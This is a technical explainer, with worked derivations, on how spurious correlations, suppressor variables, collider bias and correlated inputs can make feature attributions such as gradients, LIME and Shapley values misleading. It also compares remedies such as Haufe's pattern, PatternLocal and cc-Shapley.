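# How spurious correlations in a data-generating process can make feature-attribution explanations misleading

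## What a feature attribution claims and where correlation enters

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input contributed to it. A bank that refuses a loan can tell the applicant that her income counted heavily towards the refusal and her number of accounts hardly at all. A hospital can lay a heat map over a chest X-ray, with the warmest colours on the pixels that contributed most to the diagnosis. Most modern models are too large for anyone to follow their arithmetic, so people use these scores to check a model, look for scientific leads or decide what to change. The scores can mislead them, and one common cause is that inputs in the data correlate with the target, or with one another, for reasons unrelated to what the model's makers wanted it to learn.

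### Models, targets and three sources of correlation

A model is a function f that maps inputs x = (x₁, …, x_d) to an output f(x). The inputs, often called features, may be the columns of a patient record or the pixels of an image. Training adjusts f on recorded examples until its output comes close to the target Y, the quantity to predict. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a neural network that predicts whether a patient in critical care will die from age, existing illnesses and similar details. An attribution gives a feature such as age either one fixed score for the whole network (a global attribution) or a separate score for each patient (a local attribution).

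The records come from a data-generating process, the causal and random rules that jointly generate the inputs and the target. Training uses only the records, and very different processes can produce the same correlation in them. In the three graphs below, an arrow means "causes".

- X → Y. The input is a cause of the target. Smoking causes lung cancer, so a patient's smoking history helps to predict it. (With images the arrow usually runs the other way, since pneumonia causes the shadow on the film.)
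- X ← Z → Y. Input and target share a common cause Z, and neither acts on the other.
- X → C ← Y. Input and target both influence a third variable C, a collider. They may be independent in the population, but they become correlated once the data include only cases with a certain value of C.

Selection on a collider can create a correlation between independent conditions. Suppose that 10% of people have pneumonia and 10% have a broken rib, independently of each other, and that an archive holds X-rays only of people with at least one of the two. In the archive, everyone without a broken rib has pneumonia, while only 10% of those with a broken rib do. A model trained on the archive could learn that intact ribs are a strong sign of pneumonia.

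As a hypothetical example of a common cause, suppose two hospitals, one in the north of a region and one in the south, each stamp their own marker on their X-rays. An outbreak has reached the north, so 80% of the northern X-rays come from patients with pneumonia, compared with 20% of the southern ones. The district where a patient lives therefore influences both the marker and the disease. Each hospital supplies half the X-rays, and a shadow on the lung appears in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. Given a shadow, the probability of pneumonia is 0.90 if we ignore the marker, 0.97 with the northern marker and 0.69 with the southern one. Training that rewards accurate probabilities will therefore push a model towards using the marker, even though the marker will stop being informative when the outbreak ends.

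A correlation is spurious if it does not come from the relation the model is meant to learn and may vanish in new data. A shortcut is a spuriously correlated input that a trained model relies on. A proxy is an input that correlates with another input the model uses, whether or not the model also uses the proxy.

### How the main methods arrive at their scores

The simplest way to score part of an input is to remove or alter it and measure how much the output changes. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) write this as the output for input x minus the output for x with that part altered. The established families of methods refine this idea in different ways.

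Gradient methods compute the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The score can be this derivative or the derivative multiplied by xᵢ. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these techniques, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that an input can change the prediction substantially and still have a gradient near zero, because the function is flat around the case being explained. For example, if a model outputs x₁ + x₂ capped at 1, both gradients are zero at x₁ = x₂ = 2, although setting both inputs to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients, a widely used variant, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, so that the scores sum to the difference between the two outputs. These scores depend on the reference. For f = x₁x₂ at the point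 (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey obtain scores of ½ and ½ from the reference (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from the reference (1, 0).

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attribution scores. If LIME alters each feature without regard to the others, it can produce off-distribution inputs, which combine values in ways the data-generating process rarely or never does. The training data do little to constrain the model's behaviour on such inputs.

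Shapley values come from a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In feature attribution, the players are the model's inputs. An input's score is the change in the model's expected output when that input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs can be added one at a time.

Another family of methods trains a second model to select the inputs that matter. Sarpong and Commey describe a version by Dabkowski and Gal in which a network is trained to return, for any given image, a mask that keeps the score of the predicted class high while leaving little of the image visible. Once trained, the network explains a new image almost instantly, but it is an additional model whose own validity someone has to verify.

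In practice, these choices can change the explanation. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### The Shapley formula and two ways to remove an input

Let S be any group of inputs that leaves out input i, and let v(S), the value function, be the expected output when one knows only the values of the inputs in S. The Shapley value of input i is

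φᵢ = Σ over all S of  ( |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. The last factor is the change that input i brings when it joins S. The fraction in front of it is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The resulting scores sum to f(x) minus the average output. Shapley proved that only this rule combines such a sum with three further properties: equal scores for interchangeable players, a score of zero for a player who never changes v, and linearity when one combines games. An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d groups, so software for models with many inputs usually works from a sample of them.

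The formula leaves v open. A trained model needs a number in every slot, so something has to stand in for the inputs outside S, and there are two common rules for this. Marginal removal draws the missing values from the data without regard to the values kept:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Conditional removal draws them from their distribution given the values kept:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

With independent inputs the rules agree. With correlated inputs they can give different scores for the same model and the same prediction, as the two hospitals show. Take a model that uses only the shadow, with an output of 0.9 if there is one and 0.1 if not, and apply it to a northern film with a shadow. Its average output over all films is 0.5. Knowing the shadow alone fixes the output at 0.9 under either rule. Suppose one knows only the marker. Marginal removal draws a shadow from all the films,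 half of which have one, and the expected output stays at 0.5. Conditional removal draws from the northern films, 74% of which have a shadow, and the expected output rises to 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.692. With two inputs the formula becomes

φ(marker) = ½ × ( v({marker}) − 0.5 ) + ½ × ( 0.9 − 0.9 )

which is 0 under marginal removal and 0.096 under conditional removal. The shadow's score falls from 0.4 to 0.304 to make room. The model makes no use of the marker in either calculation.

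*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) identifies a drawback of each rule: conditional removal requires further modelling of how the inputs depend on one another, and marginal removal evaluates the model on off-distribution inputs. Researchers still disagree about which drawback is more acceptable.

Many papers call marginal removal "interventional", a term that can seriously mislead readers. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, justify it by separating the features of a real object from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Their intervention sets only the numbers, and they state that they are not talking about causal relations outside the computer. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, include those relations. In one example, the season influences the temperature,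 and the temperature influences bicycle rentals, so an intervention on the season must also shift the temperature. They named their scores "causal" because "interventional" already referred to the calculation that ignores such links. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) reconciles the two uses by treating marginal removal as a special case in which the inputs do not affect one another. For the X-rays, an "interventional" score of the marker describes how the model's output changes if someone edits the stamp in the image file, but gives no information about what would happen to a patient who moved south.

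### What the model computes, what predicts the target, what causes it

People take attributions as answers to at least three questions: what the model computes, what predicts the target in the data, and what causes the target in the world. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish these by defining when an input is irrelevant in each sense. An input is irrelevant to the model if changing it never changes f(x), whatever the values of the other inputs; otherwise, there is model dependence. It is irrelevant as a predictor if it is statistically independent of Y. It is causally irrelevant if intervening to set its value does not change the distribution of Y.

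An input can be independent of the target and still help predict it once the other inputs are known. Raskutti and colleagues show this with the "exclusive or" function. If two fair coins are tossed and Y is 1 when exactly one lands heads, knowing one coin leaves Y at fifty-fifty, but knowing both determines it.

The three questions have different answers for the hospital marker. The marker predicts pneumonia in these data but does not cause it, since changing the stamp would not change a patient's lungs. Whether a model uses the marker depends on the model. A model trained on the shadow alone ignores it, while one trained on both inputs would ideally return 0.97 or 0.69 for the same shadow, depending on the stamp. A single score for the marker cannot convey all three answers.

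The answers coincide under some conditions. Raskutti and colleagues prove that when an experimenter assigns an input at random, it is associated with the target if and only if it has a causal effect on the target. They also prove that functional relevance matches predictive value beyond the other inputs, provided that the target is an exact, sufficiently smooth function of the inputs, that this is the function being studied, and that the other inputs do not already determine the one in question. Records from ordinary hospital practice will rarely meet either set of conditions.

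Readers use feature attributions for different purposes. A developer may want to know every input a model uses so that the rest can be dropped, which requires only the model. A physician may want to be sure that a clinical model does not depend on biologically irrelevant inputs, which also requires knowledge of how the data arose. A regulator may be concerned about sex or race in hiring. Haufe and colleagues discuss these three cases and conclude that no current method can serve all three purposes at once.

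The same split appears in tests of explanation methods. Some test datasets have a known answer, often called ground truth, because their design determines which inputs are relevant. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish ground truth about the data-generating process from ground truth about the model. They choose the latter, so a faithful explanation must describe how the model reaches its prediction, even if the model relies on spurious correlations.

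### Which attributions are errors

On that view, a high score for the hospital marker is a success whenever the model uses the marker. The attribution has exposed a shortcut, and the model or its training data needs repair. An attribution misleads when its scores lead readers to a wrong answer to the question they have in mind. Four errors of this kind recur.

- Credit to an unused input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from health-survey records of 25,535 people, and left body mass index out of it. Conditional removal gave body mass index credit all the same, because it correlates with inputs that the model does use. Chen and colleagues see a use for this: such credit may reveal that a model depends implicitly on a sensitive attribute which its makers excluded. A reader who takes the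 score as a description of the model's arithmetic will be wrong.
- Credit to a used input that alone predicts nothing. Each coin in the "exclusive or" example is of this kind, and so is a suppressor, an input that a model uses only to subtract noise from another input. The credit is accurate as an account of the model. It misleads anyone who concludes that the input by itself goes together with the target.
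- Omission of a needed input. A flat stretch of the function can hide an input from a gradient method. A learned selection can leave out a switch, an input whose only role is to decide which other inputs determine the target.
- Credit driven by neither the model nor the data. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method with altered rules for the backward pass, is the standard example. Sarpong and Commey report an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which its heat maps looked much the same after random values had replaced the trained weights of an image classifier. Haufe and colleagues cite a controlled study in which explanation methods favoured visually striking parts of images, whether those parts carried information about the target, were mere nuisances, or had never appeared in training at all.

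## Derivations: inputs that only cancel noise

A suppressor helps a model by cancelling noise in another input, and it can do this even when it is unrelated to the target. Suppose one microphone picks up a voice and engine noise, and a second microphone, fixed to the engine, picks up only the engine. Subtracting the second recording from the first leaves the voice, even though the second recording alone gives no information about it.

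To derive scores for such an input, let the voice Y and the engine noise D be independent standard normal variables. The inputs are x₁ = Y + D and x₂ = D, and the best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers Y exactly. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) open *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* with the same pair of inputs. They observe that the weights, 1 and −1, make the inputs look like equal contributors, although x₂ contains only the noise that the model removes.

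### Three calculations for one prediction

If Y = 1 and D = 2, then x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and the output is 1. The derivatives of f with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and −1, so gradient times input gives scores of 3 and −2.

Shapley values require the expected output v for each group of known inputs:

| Known inputs | v under marginal removal | v under conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 3 | 1.5 |
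| x₂ only | −2 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal removal replaces an unknown input with draws that average 0, so the expected output is 3 − 0 = 3 when only x₁ is known and 0 − 2 = −2 when only x₂ is known. Under conditional removal, the expected output is the best estimate of Y from the known inputs. If only x₁ is known, that estimate is 1.5, because the voice and the engine add up to 3 and vary equally, so each is 1.5 on average. If only x₂ is known, the estimate stays at 0, because the engine gives no information about the voice.

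Marginal removal then yields

φ(x₁) = ½ (3 − 0) + ½ (1 − (−2)) = 3

φ(x₂) = ½ (−2 − 0) + ½ (1 − 3) = −2

and conditional removal yields

φ(x₁) = ½ (1.5 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = 1.25

φ(x₂) = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1.5) = −0.25

Each pair of scores sums to the output of 1, and each gives the suppressor a negative score.

### Where the negative scores come from

The arrows Y → x₁ ← D make x₁ a collider. Voice and engine are independent, but once we know that the first microphone recorded a total of 3, a louder engine implies a quieter voice. Given x₁ alone, the best estimate of Y is 1.5, and learning that D = 2 lowers it to 1. Conditional Shapley averages this drop of 0.5 with the zero change that occurs when x₂ comes first, which gives x₂ a score of −0.25. The score reflects collider bias, a correlation between Y and D that exists only among cases with the same x₁.

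For any Y and D, the same calculation gives x₂ a conditional score of (Y − D)/4, so the score varies with the voice as well as the engine. If Y = 1 and D = 0, x₂ receives +0.25 even though the second microphone records its average value.

The marginal score of −2, by contrast, is the weight of −1 multiplied by the value of 2, and does not depend on the link between the inputs. It describes the arithmetic correctly, since replacing the second input with its average of 0 would raise the output by 2. But neither −2 nor −0.25 supports the conclusion that voices tend to be quieter when the engine is loud.

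### Breakfast and blood glucose

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the same structure a medical setting in which the wrong conclusion is easier to draw. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to find out whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The reading G follows

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast and U is random noise. In the simulated population 15% of patients have diabetes, C averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25, and U has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent.

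For a glucose reading of 125, the formula implies a 7% probability of diabetes if the doctor knows nothing about breakfast. The probability falls to 3% if the patient ate 60 units of carbohydrate, and rises to 96% if the patient ate only 20, because such a small breakfast can't explain the reading. A good model therefore lowers its estimate as C rises, so high values of C get negative Shapley values. A reader could easily conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes, since an input that really did lower the risk could produce the same chart. Martin and Haufe point out that we reject this conclusion only because we know how breakfast and glucose are connected.

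Their next simulation shows that collider bias can also reverse the sign of an informative input's attribution. The patient has now fasted, and the inputs are current glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index. A high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes in the simulated process and, taken alone, is positively associated with the disease, yet its Shapley values are negative. Body mass index and diabetes both raise the sugar measurements, so among patients with equal sugar levels, a higher body mass index makes diabetes a less likely explanation for those levels.

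### Which methods credit a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for the scores of many popular methods on a problem of this type. Their target is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The input x₁ is the target plus noise, and x₂ is noise only. The two noises are Gaussian with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The classifier with the lowest possible error rate gives x₂ a weight of −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of x₁. With c = −0.8, s₁² = 1 and s₂² = 0.15, the suppressor x₂ has slightly more than twice the weight of x₁, so keeping only the input with the largest weight would discard the only informative one.

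The same methods give the scores below for the two microphones. The single-case methods again explain the case Y = 1, D = 2.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient; LIME (approximately) | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients from the reference (0, 0); marginal Shapley | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional Shapley | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Pixel flipping: rise in mean squared error when the input becomes 0 | 2 | 1 |
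| Permutation importance: rise in mean squared error when one shuffles the input across cases | 4 | 2 |
| Shapley shares of explained variance, with a new model for each group of inputs | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Shapley shares of explained variance, from the full model's weights only | 1 | 0 |
| Haufe's pattern: covariance of the input with the output | 1 | 0 |
| FIRM: spread of the average output across values of the input | 0.71 | 0 |

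The division into zero and non-zero scores for x₂ matches the one that Wilming and colleagues derived. (Their printed formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared inputs, which the method's definition does not produce for a linear model, but the suppressor's score is non-zero either way.)

Partial dependence plots and M-plots differ in the same way. A partial dependence plot shows the average output at each value of an input, with the other inputs drawn from the data regardless of that value. For x₂ it is a falling line. An M-plot averages the output only over cases that have that value, and for x₂ it is flat. Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would alter the decision, also involve the suppressor. The closest point to (3, 2) with an output of 0 is (2.5, 2.5), so each input changes by half a unit.

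Layer-wise relevance propagation and its generalisation, deep Taylor decomposition, pass relevance backwards through a neural network. Their results depend on a reference point that the user must choose. According to Wilming and colleagues, Kindermans and colleagues estimated the noise from the data and used it as the reference. The resulting methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, give the suppressor an attribution of zero. In more complex networks, other choices of reference can produce almost any explanation.

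Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to the use of statistics from the training data. This cannot be the whole reason, since conditional Shapley uses the same correlations and still gives −0.25. The methods that return zero also all relate x₂ to the output or the target without holding x₁ fixed. They find no relation because the best model's output equals Y, which is independent of D. Conditional Shapley includes a comparison in which x₁ is already known, and that comparison introduces the collider bias.

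The derivations assume a linear problem, Gaussian noise with the same covariance in both classes, a suppressor independent of the target, and a model at the theoretical optimum. Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target, and they acknowledge that the correct score for a slightly informative suppressor is unclear. They also leave out interactions between inputs, and cite work by Grömping in which M-plots were misleading when inputs interacted.

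Martin and Haufe dispute one of the favourable entries. They write that the zero for Shapley shares of explained variance holds only for the example studied and for one approximation to the Shapley formula. The microphone example shows how the approximation changes the result. A model trained on x₁ alone explains half the variance of Y, a model trained on x₂ alone explains none, and a model trained on both explains all of it. The suppressor's exact share is therefore ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The approximation avoids training the smaller models by multiplying each input's weight in the full model by its covariance with the target, which for x₂ gives −1 × 0 = 0. This product is zero for any linear model and any input uncorrelated with the target, so the result is somewhat more general than their remark suggests. The approximation has no direct counterpart for a model without fixed weights.

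### Should importance require an association with the target?

All this counts against the methods in the upper part of the table only if x₂ ought to receive no credit. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, proposed a rule that implies this, the association criterion:

xⱼ is important ⇒ xⱼ and Y are statistically dependent

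The criterion is a necessary condition, so an associated input may still be unimportant. An explanation may highlight only inputs that meet the criterion, and the data alone determine which inputs do. In the microphone example, only x₁ meets it, although both x₁ and x₂ influence the model.

The argument for the criterion is based on how people interpret explanations. If a method highlights a brain region as important for predicting a neurological disease, readers will usually assume the region is a correlate or even a cause of the disease. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly infer that one sex is at greater risk. Haufe and colleagues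 give a similar example in which blood pressure is related to a disease and age matters only because normal blood pressure changes with age. They argue that people who use attributions to check a model against expert knowledge, make discoveries or find treatment targets all assume the criterion, explicitly or implicitly. These papers support the claim about readers with examples rather than measurements.

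Many developers of attribution methods start from the opposite premise, that an explanation should credit whatever the model uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues adopt this premise by defining their known answers by the model's function rather than by the data. Janzing and colleagues' defence of marginal removal leads to the same position, since it concerns only the numbers fed into the algorithm. Haufe and colleagues also discuss an axiom by Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised Integrated Gradients. The axiom requires a feature to receive non-zero importance if an input and its reference differ only in that feature and their predictions differ.

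This axiom and the association criterion contradict each other for the microphones. If (3, 0) is the reference for (3, 2), only x₂ differs, and the output changes from 3 to 1. The axiom therefore requires credit for x₂, which the criterion forbids. No method that scores inputs against such a reference can satisfy both.

One practical argument for crediting x₂ is that an engineer maintaining the system needs to know that the model depends on it. If the second microphone fails and transmits 0, the prediction in our case jumps from 1 to 3. If the engineer removed x₂ as unimportant and retrained the model on x₁, the mean squared error would rise from 0 to 0.5.

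Haufe and colleagues reply that examples like this call into question what it means for a model to use a feature. If the engine becomes louder by one unit, both recordings rise by one and the output stays the same. If someone raises only the number x₂ by one, the output falls by one. The output therefore depends on the value entered for x₂ but not on the engine's loudness. This distinction matters when the input is a protected attribute such as sex. A non-zero weight may mean that the model exploits the attribute, or that it removes the attribute's influence from another input. In the second case, a regulator who had the attribute deleted would make the predictions depend on it. In the engine example, the best model without x₂ is x₁/2, which varies with the engine's loudness.

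Each position is sound for its own question. As a general definition of importance, however, the criterion fails on a very simple problem.

### Exclusive-or

The two coins from the earlier "exclusive or" example can serve as inputs x₁ and x₂, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Neither coin alone is associated with Y, so neither can receive credit under the association criterion. Even an explanation of a perfect model would have to credit neither input to satisfy the criterion.

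Shapley values do better here. For the case x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the expected output is ½ with no input known, ½ with either one known, and 1 with both. Each input therefore receives ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼. Marginal and conditional removal give the same result because the coins are independent. Haufe's pattern, the M-plot and FIRM all return zero for both coins. These methods assess one input at a time, which protects them from suppressors but also prevents them from detecting an interaction.

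Martin and Haufe concede that scoring inputs one at a time is insufficient, and illustrate this with the product Y = x₁·x₂ of two fair coins. Their example fails as printed, with values of 0 and 1, because the product is 1 half the time when x₁ = 1 and never when x₁ = 0, so x₁ is informative on its own. The example works with values of −1 and 1, because the product is then equivalent to exclusive-or and neither input is informative on its own.

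Gjølbye and colleagues combine an interaction with a suppressor. Starting from three independent normal variables s₁, s₂ and d, they define the inputs

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

and let the target be the sign of s₁·s₂. Taken singly, all three inputs are independent of the target. Gjølbye and colleagues nevertheless treat credit to x₁ and x₂ as correct and credit to x₃ as a false positive. That is a sensible judgement, since x₃ contains nothing but the disturbance, but the association criterion cannot justify it because it excludes all three.

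### Haufe's pattern and its local extension

Haufe's pattern converts the weights of a linear model into a description of how the inputs vary with the model's output. One multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs:

a = Cov(x)·w

The variances of x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 1, and their covariance is 1. With weights 1 and −1, the pattern is

a₁ = 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1

a₂ = 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0

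These are the covariances of each input with f. The weights recover the voice from the recordings, while the pattern gives the strength of the voice in each recording. The pattern is zero for the second microphone because its recording contains no voice.

The pattern omits information about the model. It is the same for every case, so it cannot explain why one particular prediction was high, and it assigns zero to an input that the model needs. It also requires a linear model.

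PatternLocal, by Gjølbye and colleagues, extends the calculation to non-linear models. It first uses LIME or a similar method to fit a linear formula to the model around the case in question. It then regresses each input on the formula's output over the training data, giving more weight to examples near that case. Apart from a term that stabilises the regression, an input's score is its weighted covariance with the formula's output, divided by the weighted variance of that output. Gjølbye and colleagues use the formula's output rather than the true target because regressing on the target would explain the task instead of the model.

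In their three-input example, the function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) recovers s₁·s₂. At a point with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, its derivatives with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃ are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, so a gradient attributes as much to the suppressor, x₃, as to x₁. PatternLocal changes the ratio to 1 : 2 : 0. However, the proof replaces the weighted covariances with those of the whole dataset, which is justified only if the weighting is so broad that nearly all examples count equally.

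A narrower weighting gives the suppressor a nonzero score again. For the two microphones, the broadest weighting reproduces Haufe's (1, 0). A Gaussian weighting with a standard deviation of 1 gives (0.67, −0.33), and as the neighbourhood shrinks, the scores approach (0.5, −0.5), half the original weights. Users therefore have to choose between a more local explanation and better protection from suppressors. Gjølbye and colleagues chose the width in their benchmark tests by comparing explanations with the known answer, which is not available for real data.

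PatternLocal also needs enough training examples near the case being explained, and each input must represent the same thing in all of them. Gjølbye and colleagues consider this realistic for medical scans taken from standard angles, but doubtful for ordinary photographs, where an object can appear anywhere in the frame.

### Scoring inputs in a causal context

Martin and Haufe's remedy, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), keeps the Shapley average over groups of inputs and changes how the calculation treats the inputs already in the group. It observes the input under study but sets the others by intervention, written do(S). The contribution of input i to a group S becomes

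E[ Y | xᵢ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

Setting a collider by intervention cuts the arrows that lead into it, so it no longer connects its causes.

For the microphones, assume first that x₂ itself acts on x₁, as breakfast acts on glucose. Observing x₁ = 3 alone raises the estimate of Y from 0 to 1.5. With x₂ set to 2, observing x₁ = 3 shows that Y = 1. The score of x₁ is therefore ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 1 = 1.25. The score of x₂ is 0, because observing x₂ never changes the estimate of Y, whether or not x₁ has been set. The benefit of using x₂ to remove noise from x₁ now counts towards the score of x₁. Carbohydrate likewise drops to zero in the breakfast example, and a high body mass index regains its positive score in the simulation with fasting patients.

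The scores 1.25 and 0 sum to 1.25, although the prediction is 1. Ordinary Shapley values would sum to 1 because they treat every input alike, a symmetry that cc-Shapley deliberately gives up. Intervening on all the inputs, including the one under study, would restore the symmetry, but then neither microphone would receive any credit, because changing a recording does not change the voice.

The method also depends on having the right causal graph. Suppose the engine affects both microphones and x₂ only records it. Setting x₂ to 2 by hand then leaves the noise in x₁ unknown, so the estimate of Y given x₁ = 3 stays at 1.5 and the scores become (1.5, 0). Martin and Haufe assume there are no such hidden common causes, but they say this assumption is typically an oversimplification.

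The causal graph can sometimes be inferred from the data, as an existing algorithm does for linear processes with non-Gaussian noise. Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random processes of this kind with eight inputs, and compared the regression coefficient of one input before and after adding a second input as context. Where the second input acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually shifted the coefficient considerably, while intervening on it left the coefficient unchanged. On real measurements of eight proteins with a published causal graph, cc-Shapley agreed better than ordinary Shapley values with each protein's separate association with the target. This is weak support for cc-Shapley, because Martin and Haufe regard separate associations as an incomplete measure of importance.

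Computation is also an obstacle, because with ten inputs, each input has 512 possible contexts, and each context requires its own fitted models. For images, no causal graph over the inputs is available, because a pixel's meaning changes from one picture to the next. In the form that Martin and Haufe recommend, cc-Shapley scores inputs for predicting Y under an optimal model, so it does not show what a particular trained model has learned.

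Causal knowledge would still be necessary even with unlimited data. In the exclusive-or problem above, two fair coins, x₁ and x₂, determine Y. In a second process, Y and x₂ are the fair coins, and x₁ is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so x₂ only scrambles the signal in x₁. Both processes produce the same four combinations of x₁, x₂ and Y with equal probability, so they have the same best model. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, cc-Shapley gives (¼, ¼) in the first process and (¼, 0) in the second. A method that uses only the data and the model must give the same scores for both.

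## Derivations: Shapley values when inputs are correlated

A suppressor receives credit because the model uses it, but the hospital marker received credit under conditional removal even though the model did not use it. Marginal removal avoids this error, but its scores depend on the model's outputs for combinations of inputs that may never occur. Examples with two or three inputs show both faults exactly.

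### Credit for an input the model never reads

Let x₁ be a fair coin with values 0 and 1, and let x₂ equal x₁ 90% of the time, whichever value x₁ takes. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two features' Shapley values must sum to 0.5.

| Known inputs | v under marginal removal | v under conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
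| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ alone is known. Marginal removal draws x₁ from all the data, where it is 1 half the time. Conditional removal draws it from the cases with x₂ = 1, where it is 1 in 90% of them. Marginal removal therefore gives

φ(x₁) = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

φ(x₂) = ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

and conditional removal gives

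φ(x₁) = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.9) = 0.3

φ(x₂) = ½ (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.2

The 0.2 comes entirely from the order in which x₂ joins first, when it still helps us guess x₁. The same calculation gives x₂ a score of +0.2 whenever it is 1 and −0.2 whenever it is 0. A chart of these scores over many cases would look as if the model used x₂.

Janzing and colleagues work through the extreme case, in which x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and each input receives 0.25. They explain that the score for x₂ only seems to break Shapley's guarantee of zero for a player who never changes v, because the guarantee concerns v, whereas users care about f. Under conditional removal, adding x₂ changes v, although f does not depend on x₂. Under marginal removal, an input that f does not depend on never changes v, so its exact score is always zero.

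### What a copy does to the other scores

Duplicates also affect the scores of inputs that the model does use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar and colleagues, derives the effect for conditional removal. For example, the model A·B multiplies two independent fair coins, again with values 0 and 1. At (1, 1), the expected output is ¼ with nothing known, ½ with either coin known and 1 with both known, so each coin scores 0.375. Adding C, an exact copy of B, as a third input leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the scores to 0.417 for A and 0.167 each for B and C.

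A and B had equal scores before, but A's score is now two and a half times B's. Even the combined score of B and C is only 0.333. A's score rises because A adds ½ when it joins after B or C but only ¼ when it joins first, and a third player makes joining first less likely. Kumar and colleagues apply this to a fairness audit in which B is a sensitive attribute and C is a harmless-looking column that matches it perfectly. Two auditors who disagree about whether to list C as an input would report different numbers for the same function.

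Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which use causal knowledge to decide such cases. They average only over orders in which causes join before their effects. If we know that C is an effect of B, C always joins after B, adds nothing and scores 0. For the coins, if the three permitted orders count equally, A keeps its 0.417 and B gets 0.333, because A precedes B in only one of them. These are not the scores A and B have without the copy, although Kumar and colleagues write that they would be.

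### Two models that agree on every real case

Suppose two thermometers in the same room always give the same reading, and x₁ and x₂ are their deviations from the average temperature. Both inputs then have a mean of zero, and x₁ = x₂ in all the data. Compare two models:

f = x₁

g = 101·x₁ − 100·x₂

Both return x₁ on every real case, so we can't tell them apart with any amount of real data. The expected outputs for the case (1, 1) are as follows.

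| Known inputs | f, marginal | g, marginal | f and g, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | −100 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Marginal removal gives scores of (1, 0) for f and (101, −100) for g. Conditional removal gives (0.5, 0.5) for both.

The marginal scores for g describe its formula correctly, and an engineer could learn from them that the output would jump from 1 to 101 if the second thermometer failed and transmitted 0. But a reader who concludes from the −100 that warmth lowers the prediction would be wrong about every case that has ever occurred. Conditional removal avoids this mistake because it evaluates the models only on real combinations of readings, but for the same reason it cannot show that f ignores the second thermometer or that g would fail badly without it.

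The models f and g are equally accurate on the data, so the training procedure determines which one is chosen. Ridge regression, for example, penalizes the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1 for f and 20,201 for g, but only 0.5 for the model (x₁ + x₂)/2, which makes the same predictions on the data. Ridge regression would therefore move towards this third model, whose marginal scores are (0.5, 0.5). The marginal scores of duplicated inputs can therefore depend on a technical choice made during training.

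### Evaluating a model on inputs that never occur

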